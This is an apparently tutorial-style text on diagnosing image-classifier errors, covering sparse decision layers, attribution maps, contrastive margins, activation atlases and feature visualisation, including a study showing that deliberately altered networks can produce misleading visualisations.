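Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could see the responsible feature in the image. Workers saw a misclassified image without its labels, along with synthetic pictures of the features that most favoured the wrong and the right class. They judged the wrong class's feature to be present in 71% of images and to be the better match in 60%. For a randomly chosen feature, the figures were 17% and 11%. This suggests that the network made many of the errors in response to something visible. But a random feature is a weak control, because it may not have been active. A harder test would use a feature that was strongly active but contributed little to the margin.

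The sparse layer also helps explain the confusion matrix. Wong and colleagues found that the more features two classes shared, the more often the network tended to confuse them. It confused "pier" and "suspension bridge" in 16% of cases in one direction and 24% in the other. Wong and colleagues illustrated the overlap with five features the network used for both.

Features with equal weights for pier and bridge add the same amount to both logits, so they cancel in the margin between the two classes. These features may still raise both logits well above those of the other 998 classes, leaving small differences in the contributions of other features to decide between pier and bridge.

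The sparse layer is a new classifier, so it may make different mistakes from the original. When Wong and colleagues added a chain-link fence or water to photographs, the sparse layer's answers consistently changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". The same edits only sometimes fooled the original dense layer. Anyone using a sparse layer to trace an error should first check that the original network makes the same error on that image.

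Later work has made these layers sparser still. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet using only 0.24% of the weights, and generally higher accuracy than Wong and colleagues' layer at the same sparsity. *QPM* (2025) gives every class the same small number of features, and similar classes, such as Rottweiler and Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, share some of them. As *MonoQPM* (2026) explains, an optimisation procedure selects features and assigns them to classes, typically at most five per class, and further training then adapts the features to their classes. Every weight is one or zero, so without biases the margin is the total activation of the features that belong only to the wrong class, minus that of the features that belong only to the right one.

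*DINO-QPM* (2026) adds the same kind of layer to a vision foundation model, a large network pretrained for general use. All these designs make errors easier to interpret, but they require a network built or retrained for the purpose, so they can't directly explain an error that an existing network has already made.

### Too much of one feature or too little of another

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, left the network unchanged and searched for a small set of changes to its last-layer activations that would produce the right label. They started with no changes and adjusted the activations to reduce the error, using an elastic-net penalty to keep the changes few and small. A feature was excessive if the search lowered its activation and insufficient if the search raised it. They then took the five highest-ranked features for each misclassified image and counted how often each feature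 appeared across all the errors in a class.

For the high-top, this search might rank the toe cap above the shaft, although the shaft has the largest contribution. Adding one unit of toe cap activation lowers the margin by 2.0, while removing one unit of shaft activation lowers it by 1.7, so correcting the error through the toe cap takes a smaller change in activation. To find what produced the actual margin, an investigator should use the contributions instead.

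Ju and colleagues also tested whether comparing classes matters when repairing a network. They trained classifiers on five kinds of animal, using training images in which one class always appeared with a particular object or setting, such as dogs with chairs. They tested the classifiers on images of that class without the object or setting. After finding the features that seemed responsible for the errors, they retrained the last layer in two ways, one reducing each feature's contribution to the affected class's logit and the other reducing its effect on that class's probability, which depends on how the feature's weights differ between classes.

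The second method raised accuracy in all five cases, by 3 to 23 percentage points. Reducing the single-logit contribution lowered accuracy in three cases, although it did better than the second method for dogs with water. The test is small, but its results are consistent with the shift argument.

Gains on more established tests were uneven. One test used photographs of water birds and land birds, and 95% of the training images showed the bird against its usual background. The edit raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 66.0% to 68.4%. Accuracy rose to 72.4% when Ju and colleagues chose which stage of retraining to keep based on its accuracy on the weaker class. A rival method that used an additional dataset of labelled concepts reached 83.6%.

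In a flower dataset, Ju and colleagues found a feature that responded to watermarks on photographs of sweet peas. Editing three features raised accuracy on the worst class from 33% to 58%, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. They chose the three by hand after viewing pictures of the 30 highest-ranked features, so the result also depended on their judgement.

### Barlow and failures across a whole class

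Barlow, an earlier method described in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), searches for features that predict errors across many images. It groups the images either by their true label, which helps explain which sneakers the network misses, or by the label the network gave them, which helps explain which images it wrongly calls boots.

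Barlow records the last-layer activations of a separate, robust network, whose features are easier to visualise. It keeps the 20 activations that carry the most information about whether the examined network is wrong. It then fits a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on these activations, to find groups of images with high error rates.

A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the purses in ImageNet's training set. Among purses with a low activation for a feature that seemed to respond to buckles, the error rate was 41.8%, and this group contained 64% of the errors on purses. Of the images that the network labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", 20.9% were something else. The figure rose to 31.8% when a feature associated with dog collars had a low activation.

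For 60% of the true classes, Barlow found, with a single split, a group that contained at least 20% of the errors and had an error rate at least 10 points above average. It found such a group for only 21% of the predicted classes. The same images were used to choose each split and to measure the rise in errors, so the rise may look somewhat larger than it would on new images.

These are correlations, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. Purses without buckles may be hard to classify for another reason, such as an unusual shape. If the examined network isn't the robust one, it may not even have a buckle feature. Barlow is therefore useful for suggesting features to look for, but it doesn't show what contributed to any particular image's margin.

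Singla and colleagues used a Mechanical Turk study to test whether people could understand the features. For each grouping, they selected 60 classes with high, middling and low error rates, and ten features per class, giving 1,200 visualisations. Each showed the images that activated the feature most, heat maps of where it was active, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. They collected 5,971 answers from 312 workers. For more than 800 features, the workers' average ratings for ease of description and confidence were above 3.

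Workers found the heat maps most helpful in 43% of answers, the altered images in 18%, both in 32% and neither in 7%. "Neither" was the majority answer for only 11 of the 1,200 features. But workers didn't always agree about a feature, even when it was easy to describe. For one feature that Singla and colleagues list as easy, from the class "scuba diver", the five short descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

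The second study involved 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, where most of the researchers also worked. In one-hour sessions, each examined errors of the robust ResNet-50 in two groups of images. One group came from five that the researchers had selected because their features were easy to describe, and the other was chosen at random. All 14 could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe those of both. The other four had trouble with features that combined several things, such as sky and wires, or couldn't tell how a feature's appearance related to its activation.

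Participants noticed several suspicious features, including one that seemed to detect hair but affected the class "seat belt". Most of the repairs they proposed involved collecting more data. In a private survey at the end, participants were generally positive about Barlow. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody carried out the repairs. The study shows that practitioners found Barlow understandable and useful for generating ideas, but not that they identified the true causes.

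### Recent decompositions

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, measured how many last-layer features are enough to reproduce a prediction. They sorted the features by their contribution to the predicted class's logit, started with the biases alone, and added features in that order until the predicted class had the highest logit. The median number needed was one for ResNet-50, three for a vision transformer, and four and seven for two other networks. Active features were often not selected. In one class, a feature was active in 93.0% of images but appeared in only 9.3% of the explanations.

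For the high-top, this procedure would stop after the shaft, which alone gives a boot logit of 2.80 and a sneaker logit of −0.60. This identifies the main reason for the error but omits the toe cap, which hides how close the network came to the right answer. The order of selection also depends on the weights for a single class. In the altered network, with 2 added to every lace weight, the procedure would select the laces first and then the shaft, although the two networks always give the same label.

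*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) divides the margin between the two classes among concepts rather than single channels. The method approximates each embedding as a mixture of ten concept vectors, found from patterns that recur in images of one class. To calculate the contributions, it increases all the concepts together from zero to their actual values and adds up each concept's effect on the margin along the way. If only a linear layer follows, each contribution is the concept's amount multiplied by the difference between its weights for the two classes.

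The network often confused beagles with English foxhounds. One concept that was important for recognising beagles did little to distinguish the two breeds, and another beagle concept favoured "English foxhound". Much of the evidence raised both logits, so it partly cancelled out. The network confused beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and in that comparison more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

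Visser and colleagues then removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This affected the margin more than removing random concepts. It also affected the margin more than removing the concepts most important for the class overall, particularly when the removed concepts favoured the rival class. The mixture only approximates the embedding, so they advise caution about the exact size of each contribution. Their results come from a single ResNet-50.

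The size of a contribution also depends on the point it is measured from. The footwear table measures every feature from zero, whereas *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) measures concepts from an artificial reference point at which the network is highly uncertain. A feature that is always somewhat active would contribute less when measured from such a point.

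Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a network in which every logit is an exact sum of concept contributions, even when the concepts come from earlier layers. Its ImageNet accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the original network. They examined a photograph of basketball that their network labelled "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both logits, while one other concept contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball".

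Parchami-Araghi and colleagues conclude that the shared concepts confused the network. This helps explain why the two classes were close, but the differences between each shared concept's contributions to the two classes, together with the two exclusive concepts, put "volleyball" ahead. Removing a concept in an earlier layer may change the logit by more or less than its stated contribution, because the effective weights in this network depend on the activations.

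### What the sum leaves open

The footwear table was easy to interpret because its rows had names. In a real network they would have only numbers, and someone would have to look at images to find out what each entry responds to. An investigator can also divide the same margin among channels or concept vectors, which gives different contributions with the same total.

The table lists a contribution of +3.40 for the shaft activation of 2.0, but even if the name is correct, it doesn't show what in the photograph produced that activation. It could have been the canvas above the ankle, a trouser leg behind the shoe or a shadow on the backdrop, since all three would give the same row in the table.

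## Which parts of the image supplied the evidence for the wrong label?

An attribution map, usually drawn as colours laid over the picture, could show which part of the photograph produced the high-top's shaft activation. Most of the dozens of published methods for computing such maps build on one of four ideas: covering parts of the picture, weighting the channels of a late layer, adding up gradients, or passing a score backwards through the network. Researchers often apply these methods to a single logit, but the formulas below apply them to the margin *m*.

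### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one region *r* of the picture *x* with a neutral fill, such as grey, runs the network again and measures how far the margin falls:

score(*r*) = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* with *r* covered)

A positive score means the region was evidence for "ankle boot". The method doesn't require access to the inside of the network, but the network has to be run once for every region. Sliding a 7 by 7 square across a Fashion-MNIST picture one pixel at a time takes 484 runs.

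The result of an occlusion test depends on what fills the covered area, because a grey square has edges and a colour of its own. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the smallest set of pixels from which the network can still recognise a class, and fills in the rest. Across ten images, the average probability of the class was 0.682 with a grey fill and 0.934 with a blurred one. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows both shoes of a pair, covering the shaft of only one may change the result little.

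### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the channels of a late convolutional layer, typically the last. Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*. The method gives each channel a weight αₖ, the average rate at which the margin rises with the channel's activations. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

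αₖ = average over all (*i*, *j*) of ∂*m*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

The standard version uses a single logit in place of *m*. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) proposed a difference between logits instead.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that late channels tend to carry more information about classes than single pixels do, but that pooling has reduced their resolution. ResNet-50, for example, turns a picture 224 pixels wide into a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell of the map covers 32 by 32 pixels.

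If the network averages each channel and feeds the averages straight into the last layer, Grad-CAM's channel weights are proportional to the weights in the footwear table. Before negative totals are removed, the map then splits the margin into contributions from each position, apart from the biases and a constant factor. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map rearranges the class score and so isn't independent evidence about the decision.

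### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the margin with respect to a pixel can be a poor guide to how much that pixel contributed. Suppose the margin rises by 6 per unit of brightness until the pixel reaches 0.5 and then stays level. At a brightness of 0.8, the gradient is zero, although the pixel has raised the margin by 3.

Integrated gradients starts from a reference picture *x*′, such as a black one, and gradually fades in the real picture. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

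score(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*m*(*x*′ + *t* · (*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

In the example, the gradient is 6 for the first five-eighths of the fade and zero after that. Its average is 3.75, and 0.8 × 3.75 gives the correct contribution of 3. Over the whole picture, the scores add up to the real picture's margin minus the reference's margin. Visser and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to divide a margin among concepts.

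A pixel with the same value in the image and the reference always scores zero, however much the network relies on it. With a black reference, the black canvas of a high-top sneaker would score zero, but the white toe cap could get a nonzero score. An investigator should therefore try more than one reference before concluding that a region didn't matter.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. Let *a*ᵢ be the activation of unit *i*, *w*(*i*, *j*) the weight that carries it to unit *j* in the next layer, and *R*ⱼ the share, or relevance, that unit *j* has received. One common rule is

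*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*a*ᵢ · *w*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ *a*ₖ · *w*(*k*, *j*)] · *R*ⱼ

Each unit passes on everything it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. In practice, programs adjust the denominator slightly to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

The rule leaves out the bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Suppose a unit receives 0.06 and 0.04 from two inputs and adds a bias of 1.90, so its output is 2.00, and its relevance is also 2.00. The rule assigns 1.20 and 0.80 to the inputs, although nearly all of the output came from the bias, which is the same for every picture. If the inputs supplied 0.06 and −0.05, the bias were 1.99 and the relevance were still 2.00, the inputs' scores would be 12 and −10.

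Another rule treats the bias as an extra input whose activation is always 1. In the first example, the inputs then keep their 0.06 and 0.04, and the bias receives 1.90. The pixel scores no longer add up to the output, and the difference is the amount the biases supplied. If the network's only non-linear steps are setting negative sums to zero and taking maxima, this rule gives the same scores as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. The rule that ignores biases would also give these scores if such a network had none, but when biases are large, it can make faint parts of a picture look important.

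### Mapping the margin instead of one logit

The footwear example shows why the choice of output matters. Suppose that the area above the ankle supplies 1.8 of the high-top's shaft activation, 0.4 of its lace activation and 0.4 of its dark-surface activation. The instep supplies 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 of the same three. The toe supplies the remaining 0.5 for laces and 0.1 for dark surface, as well as all 1.2 of the toe-cap activation. Multiplying by the weights from the last section gives each region's contribution:

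| Region | Boot logit | Boot logit after adding 2 to every class's lace weight | Sneaker logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the ankle | +2.84 | +3.64 | −0.34 | +3.18 |
| Instep | +0.58 | +1.78 | +0.27 | +0.31 |
| Toe | −0.44 | +0.56 | +2.09 | −2.53 |
| Total | 2.98 | 5.98 | 2.02 | 0.96 |

Adding 2 to every class's lace weight does not change the probabilities, but it makes the boot map highlight the whole shoe, including the toe, which is the strongest evidence against "ankle boot". The margin map, which shows boot minus sneaker, is the same before and after this change and highlights only the area above the ankle. Grad-CAM would hide the toe's negative contribution, but an investigator can see it by also making a map for sneaker minus boot.

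Setpal and Liu (2026) prove this more generally in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. Adding the same pattern to every class's map changes neither the probabilities nor the difference between any two maps. They compute each map by multiplying gradients by activations at each position and then summing over the channels. If the last layer is linear and has no biases, the difference between two classes' maps sums exactly to the difference between their logits.

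Much of the evidence can lie outside the object. In a ResNet-50 that distinguished water birds from land birds, the background supplied an estimated 46% of the prediction score on average. Accuracy fell from 98% to 41% when the birds appeared in the other group's usual surroundings.

Contrastive maps can also help when a photograph contains both classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), ordinary relevance propagation produced the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant", marking both animals. The contrastive version marked only pixels on the animal that matched the label. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?". *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) builds a network that estimates where the deciding cue was. It can compare the maps for an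 Afghan hound and a gazelle hound, or add up the maps for all dog breeds to show where the evidence for any dog lies.

It is harder to show that contrastive maps are more accurate. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) examined a method that starts from the softmax probability of a class instead of its logit. The original evaluation scored maps by their effect on that probability, so according to the review, the contrastive version would obviously score higher. The main argument for mapping the margin comes from the arithmetic of logits and probabilities.

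### What would have to change?

A map of the margin shows what favoured the wrong label in the existing picture. Counterfactual methods also show a change that would have led the network to choose the other label, as Mertes and colleagues did by adding or removing boot shafts. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) combines the two approaches by generating a version of the picture that belongs to the other class, then computing an attribution map from the pair. For the high-top, the second picture might be a similar shoe without a shaft, and the map would score the places where the two shoes differ. The map is only as informative as the generated picture. If the generator also changes the sole, the investigator has to work out which change mattered.

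In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) use activations from real pictures instead of generating new ones. They designed their method for closely related classes, where ordinary maps tend to cover the whole object. In their example, these maps look much the same whether the network correctly labels a Laysan albatross or mistakes it for a frigatebird.

The method weakens the activations around one position at a time in the last convolutional layer and scores each position by how far the prediction falls. It then replaces the activations at the highest-scoring position in the misclassified picture with similar ones from a set of 20 correctly classified pictures, favouring replacements that also raise the probability of the right class. It repeats this until the label is correct, or stops after 100 replacements. Comparing the activations before and after produces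 two maps, one of regions that supported the wrong class and one of regions that supported the right class after the change.

For the high-top, the method might replace the activations above the ankle with activations from the collar of a low-cut sneaker. This would be more specific than a heat map of the whole shoe. But the edited activations may not correspond to any possible photograph, so a change that works inside the network may differ from any change someone could make to the shoe.

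### Splitting activation vectors

Kim and colleagues developed a form of backward propagation that keeps all the channels at one position together. Their method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition, treats the activations at a position as a vector *v*ⱼ. The layer's arithmetic builds this vector as a sum of partial vectors *u*(*i*, *j*), one from each position *i* in the layer below. The share that position *i* receives is

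μ(*i*, *j*) = [*u*(*i*, *j*) · *v*ⱼ] / ‖*v*ⱼ‖²

where the dot is the inner product and ‖*v*ⱼ‖ is the length of the vector. A partial vector gets a large share if it is long and points the same way as the total. Suppose that the total is (3, 4) and two positions supplied (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their shares are 9/25 and 16/25, or 0.36 and 0.64. The shares for each vector add up to one, and a partial vector that points against the total gets a negative share. Multiplying the shares along every path down to the image shows which pixels produced each vector in the last convolutional layer.

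To build a map for one class, the method scores each of those vectors much as Grad-CAM does, subtracts the vector's average score across all the classes, and keeps only positive results. This removes evidence common to all the classes, but a feature shared by sneakers and ankle boots can still score far above the average. To isolate a confusion between those two classes, an investigator would subtract the sneaker score instead of the average.

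Kim and colleagues compared their maps with those of other methods on 752 ImageNet images that came with object outlines. One of their measures was fidelity. To calculate it, they set 200 randomly chosen pixels to zero, recorded how far the target logit fell, and added up the map's scores for those pixels. They repeated this many times with different random selections. Fidelity is the correlation between the drops and the sums. A value of 1 means the sums perfectly predict the relative sizes of the drops, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

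On ResNet-50, the best map from Sharing Ratio Decomposition scored 0.142 and Grad-CAM scored 0.128. Much of this gap may come from resolution, since the first map had 28 by 28 cells and Grad-CAM's had 7 by 7. At 7 by 7, Sharing Ratio Decomposition scored 0.130. LayerCAM, a finer variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.135 at 28 by 28. Integrated gradients scored within 0.02 of zero, and one version of relevance propagation scored 0.012.

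All these correlations are low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear relationship accounts for, which is about 2% for 0.142 and 1.6% for 0.128. The test itself is probably part of the reason. It alters only 200 pixels, or 0.4% of a 224 by 224 picture, and altering pixels scattered at random seldom removes a whole eyelet or seam. Any two selections also cover a similar mix of regions, so their sums differ little. The altered pixels may also add specks that the network responds to.

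A low fidelity score therefore doesn't show that a map highlights the wrong region. But the test gives little reason to trust a map's exact values, or to choose between methods over a difference of 0.014. The test also used a single logit, so it doesn't measure how well a map explains the margin between two classes. A later section covers insertion and deletion curves and weight-randomisation tests, which check maps in other ways.

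### Comparing failures with similar successes

A map of one misclassified picture is hard to interpret without a normal map to compare it with. *VISCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that provides this comparison. It groups images by their embeddings and lists the groups on which the network's accuracy is less than half its overall accuracy. When a user selects one, the program finds a group that the network classifies accurately and whose average embedding is closest to that of the selected group. The user can then open Grad-CAM maps for images from both groups.

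Lee and colleagues demonstrated the program on a ResNet-50 that classified people in photographs as smiling or not smiling. They had deliberately made black hair and smiling occur together more often in the training data. In one group, where the network was right only 36.4% of the time, it often labelled black-haired people as smiling when they weren't. The map they show for this group highlights the forehead, near the hair. The map for a similar group with 86.1% accuracy highlights the mouth.

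Another group had no obvious theme. The network labelled everyone in it as not smiling, with an accuracy of 40%. The example map for this group highlights the background, whereas the map for the matching accurate group highlights the face. Brightening the photographs revealed text and coloured stripes behind the people, many of whom were athletes in stadiums.

The comparison helps because the network represents the two groups similarly, so a difference between their maps is more likely to be related to the error. For footwear, an investigator could compare misclassified high-tops with high-tops that the network labelled correctly. But Lee and colleagues planted the hair bias themselves, and the users in their scenarios are hypothetical. Their examples show that maps can be consistent with a known cause, but not how often the comparison would reveal an unknown one.

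A much larger test suggests caution. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital and at sites in the United States and Vietnam. They scored each attribution map by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the picture the chest covered. If errors came with implausible maps, this score should have separated true findings from false ones.

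The map score barely helped to identify errors at the original hospital, where its AUC was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. The distance between the network's score and its decision threshold did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. In Vietnam, the convolutional network's maps were more informative, with an AUC of 0.618, but the distance from the threshold still did better, at 0.685. The map score is coarse, since a network that mistakes one shadow in the lung for another will still have a map centred on the chest. In many errors, the network may be using the right part of the picture but misinterpreting it.

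### The goldfish labelled as a roundworm

*Explaining Failure* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2020) starts with a photograph of goldfish that VGG16, an older convolutional network, labelled "roundworm". Grad-CAM and several other methods all highlighted the fish, which is where a person would expect to find evidence for "goldfish".

Hartley and colleagues looked for filters in the last convolutional layer that behaved unusually. They scored each filter by multiplying its activations by their gradients and averaging over the picture, then recorded the usual range of scores for every class in the training data. A filter counts as "surprising" if its score for a new picture is above the 99.9th percentile for the true class. If its score is below the 0.1th percentile, and the filter is normally important for that class, the network was "expecting" a feature that the picture lacked.

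In the goldfish photograph, one surprising filter responded mainly to the lower fish. The training pictures that most activated this filter showed wheels. When the researchers covered the lower fish, the network labelled the picture correctly.

The researchers tried the same repair on all of VGG16's errors in the ImageNet validation set. They divided each picture into small patches, ranked the patches using gradients that passed only through the most surprising filter, and replaced the highest-ranked patches with the average colour. This corrected the classifications of 5,116 pictures, about 36% of the errors. Ranking the patches by ordinary gradients corrected 4,554, about 32%.

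Both totals count a picture as corrected if any of 44 combinations of patch size and number of patches worked. No single combination corrected more than 1,459 pictures with the surprising filter or 1,180 with ordinary gradients. Random patches might also have corrected some pictures over that many attempts, but the study reports no such comparison. The method needs the true label, so it can only help explain errors that are already known.

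Covering a region of an image can't reveal the cause of an error when the cause is a missing feature. Hartley and colleagues studied a misclassified photograph of a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, on a red surface. To recognise Gila monsters, the network normally used a filter that usually responded to pale ground around the animal. After they recoloured the surface white, the network gave the right label. A map of the evidence for the wrong label could have highlighted the red ground, but it couldn't have shown that pale ground was missing.

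The average filter score was below the class's training mean in 86.6% of the pictures VGG16 misclassified, compared with 45.9% of those it classified correctly. This suggests that most errors come from missing features, but the average had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the network's logits, so it mostly shows that the right class had a low logit. It doesn't measure how much evidence the picture contained for the wrong class, which also affects the margin between the two classes.

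The original goldfish maps could also be accurate. Covering the lower fish corrected the label, so that fish probably supplied evidence for the error. But the maps couldn't show that the fish activated a filter that usually responds to wheels. Even the filter doesn't fully explain the mistake, because Hartley and colleagues didn't compare its contributions to the goldfish and roundworm logits. Similarly, a bright patch above the ankle of the high-top could come from a filter for tall shafts, rows of eyelets or dark cloth. To tell which, researchers would need to find out what else activates the filter.

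## What does a feature that favoured the wrong label respond to?

Suppose the "high shaft" row of the footwear table comes from channel 417 of a network, and an investigator has not yet identified what the channel responds to. Misidentifying it can lead to a repair that doesn't work. If the channel responds to dark cloth rather than shafts, for example, adding more high-tops to the training set may not fix the error.

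### Looking at the images that activate it most

The simplest method is to run the network on many images and look at the ones that activate the channel most strongly. If the top twenty all show tall boots, "high shaft" is a reasonable guess. Hartley and colleagues used this method to find that a filter behind the goldfish error usually responded to wheels.

The guess can be wrong because many properties of photographs occur together. Tall boots are often dark, for example, so twenty pictures of tall boots also fit the name "dark leather". The guess can also be wrong because the top of the list shows only the strongest responses. If the high-top's activation of 2.0 is far below a riding boot's, images with activations close to 2.0 are a better guide to what the network detected in the high-top. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, count access to the whole range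 of activations as a big advantage of real images over synthetic ones.

### Synthesising an image that activates it

Feature visualisation creates a new image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step, it calculates how the channel's activation *f*(*x*) would change with each pixel of the image *x*, then adjusts the pixels to raise it:

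*x*(next) = *x*(now) + η · ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

where η sets the size of the step. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this may find only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different pictures.

In principle, the finished image should contain only what raises the activation, so dark leather should not appear if it merely accompanies shafts in the training photographs. But Olah and colleagues found that the plain procedure fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the channel strongly. They don't fully understand why, but they suspect that pooling and filters that skip positions introduce these patterns into the gradient.

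The usual remedy is a regulariser, a constraint that pushes the image towards something more natural. Olah and colleagues describe three families. Frequency penalisation discourages fine patterns, for example by subtracting a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the procedure maximises

*f*(*x*) − λ · Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. This also weakens genuine edges. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the channel after a small movement. Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. They give the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which details came from the network under examination. A synthetic boot might have laces only because the generator usually draws boots with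 laces.

A single synthetic image may also show only one thing that a channel responds to. To counter this, Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For one channel, the single image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded mainly to the texture of fur. Real images, including one of a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture, broadly supported this.

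### Activation atlases and the baseball

Channels seldom act alone, so it also helps to visualise combinations of activations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps the combinations that occur in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The researchers ran the network on a million images and, for each image, recorded the vector of all channel activations at one randomly chosen position. They used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell and synthesised an image for each average.

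They also estimated how much each vector *h* affected the logit of every class *c*:

effect(*c*) = Σₖ *h*ₖ · ∂*z*(*c*)/∂*h*ₖ

and averaged the estimates within each cell. Where the rest of the network is linear, this is the same multiplication of activations by weights as in the footwear table. For earlier layers it is an approximation.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues positioned features by the difference between their effects on the two logits, which estimates each feature's contribution to the margin. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one feature on the shark side had its strongest effects on the logits of various balls, especially "baseball". It seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would favour "great white shark".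 When the researchers pasted in a small baseball, the label did change to "great white shark", and with a larger one it changed to "baseball".

Another comparison suggested that the network used features of steam locomotives to recognise scuba divers' air tanks. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", but pasting them into a picture of a frying pan had a weaker effect. This was consistent with the atlas, where the estimated effects of noodles on the two logits differed less.

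Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. Across all comparisons, not just the baseball, the patches changed the label to the intended class in about two images out of five, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and most effective size for each image. To check that the patches weren't simply covering evidence for the original class, they compared them with patches of random noise.

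The experiment shows that an atlas can reveal features capable of causing an error. But the researchers tested only one network, and they note that they could not find such a patch for some pairs of classes. They also created the errors themselves. When the network labels a whale as a shark in a picture with no baseball, a different feature may be responsible.

An atlas can also hide the feature an investigator needs. It shows only combinations that occur in the sampled images, and its layout depends on the UMAP settings and grid size. If a cell contains a few canvas high-tops and many leather boots, its average will mostly reflect the boots.

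### When a visualisation has nothing to do with photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised a more serious objection to feature visualisation by building networks whose visualisations were unrelated to how they processed photographs. They took advantage of the fact that synthetic images are easy to distinguish from photographs at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture. They trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and used it to switch between two existing units. In their example, unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. Their circuit amounts to a new unit *A*:

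*A* = max(0, *F* − *k* · (1 − *E*)) + max(0, *D* − *k* · *E*)

where *k* is a very large constant. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the second term is zero and *A* equals *F*. For a synthetic image, *E* is 0, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *D*. Unit *A* therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, which rearranged the visualisations of all the classes. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a slightly different circuit, they made visualisations show the Mona Lisa. They also found a method that needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually produce much larger activations than photographs. They added units that stay at zero for photographs and become active only when activations exceed the range photographs produce. This gave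 all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy.

Both methods require someone to alter the network deliberately. This matters to an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide, but less to someone tracing an error in their own network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between synthetic images and photographs stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processed the two kinds of image largely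 differently, even when it assigned them to the same class.

The third part of the objection is mathematical. A visualisation shows, at best, the image that activates a unit most, and units that share this image can respond very differently to others. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the network, seeing the images with the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee a useful prediction of the unit's activation on a new image, or even a correct answer about whether it will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. A synthetic picture of a tall boot could come from a channel that responds only to tall boots or from one that responds almost as strongly to teapots.

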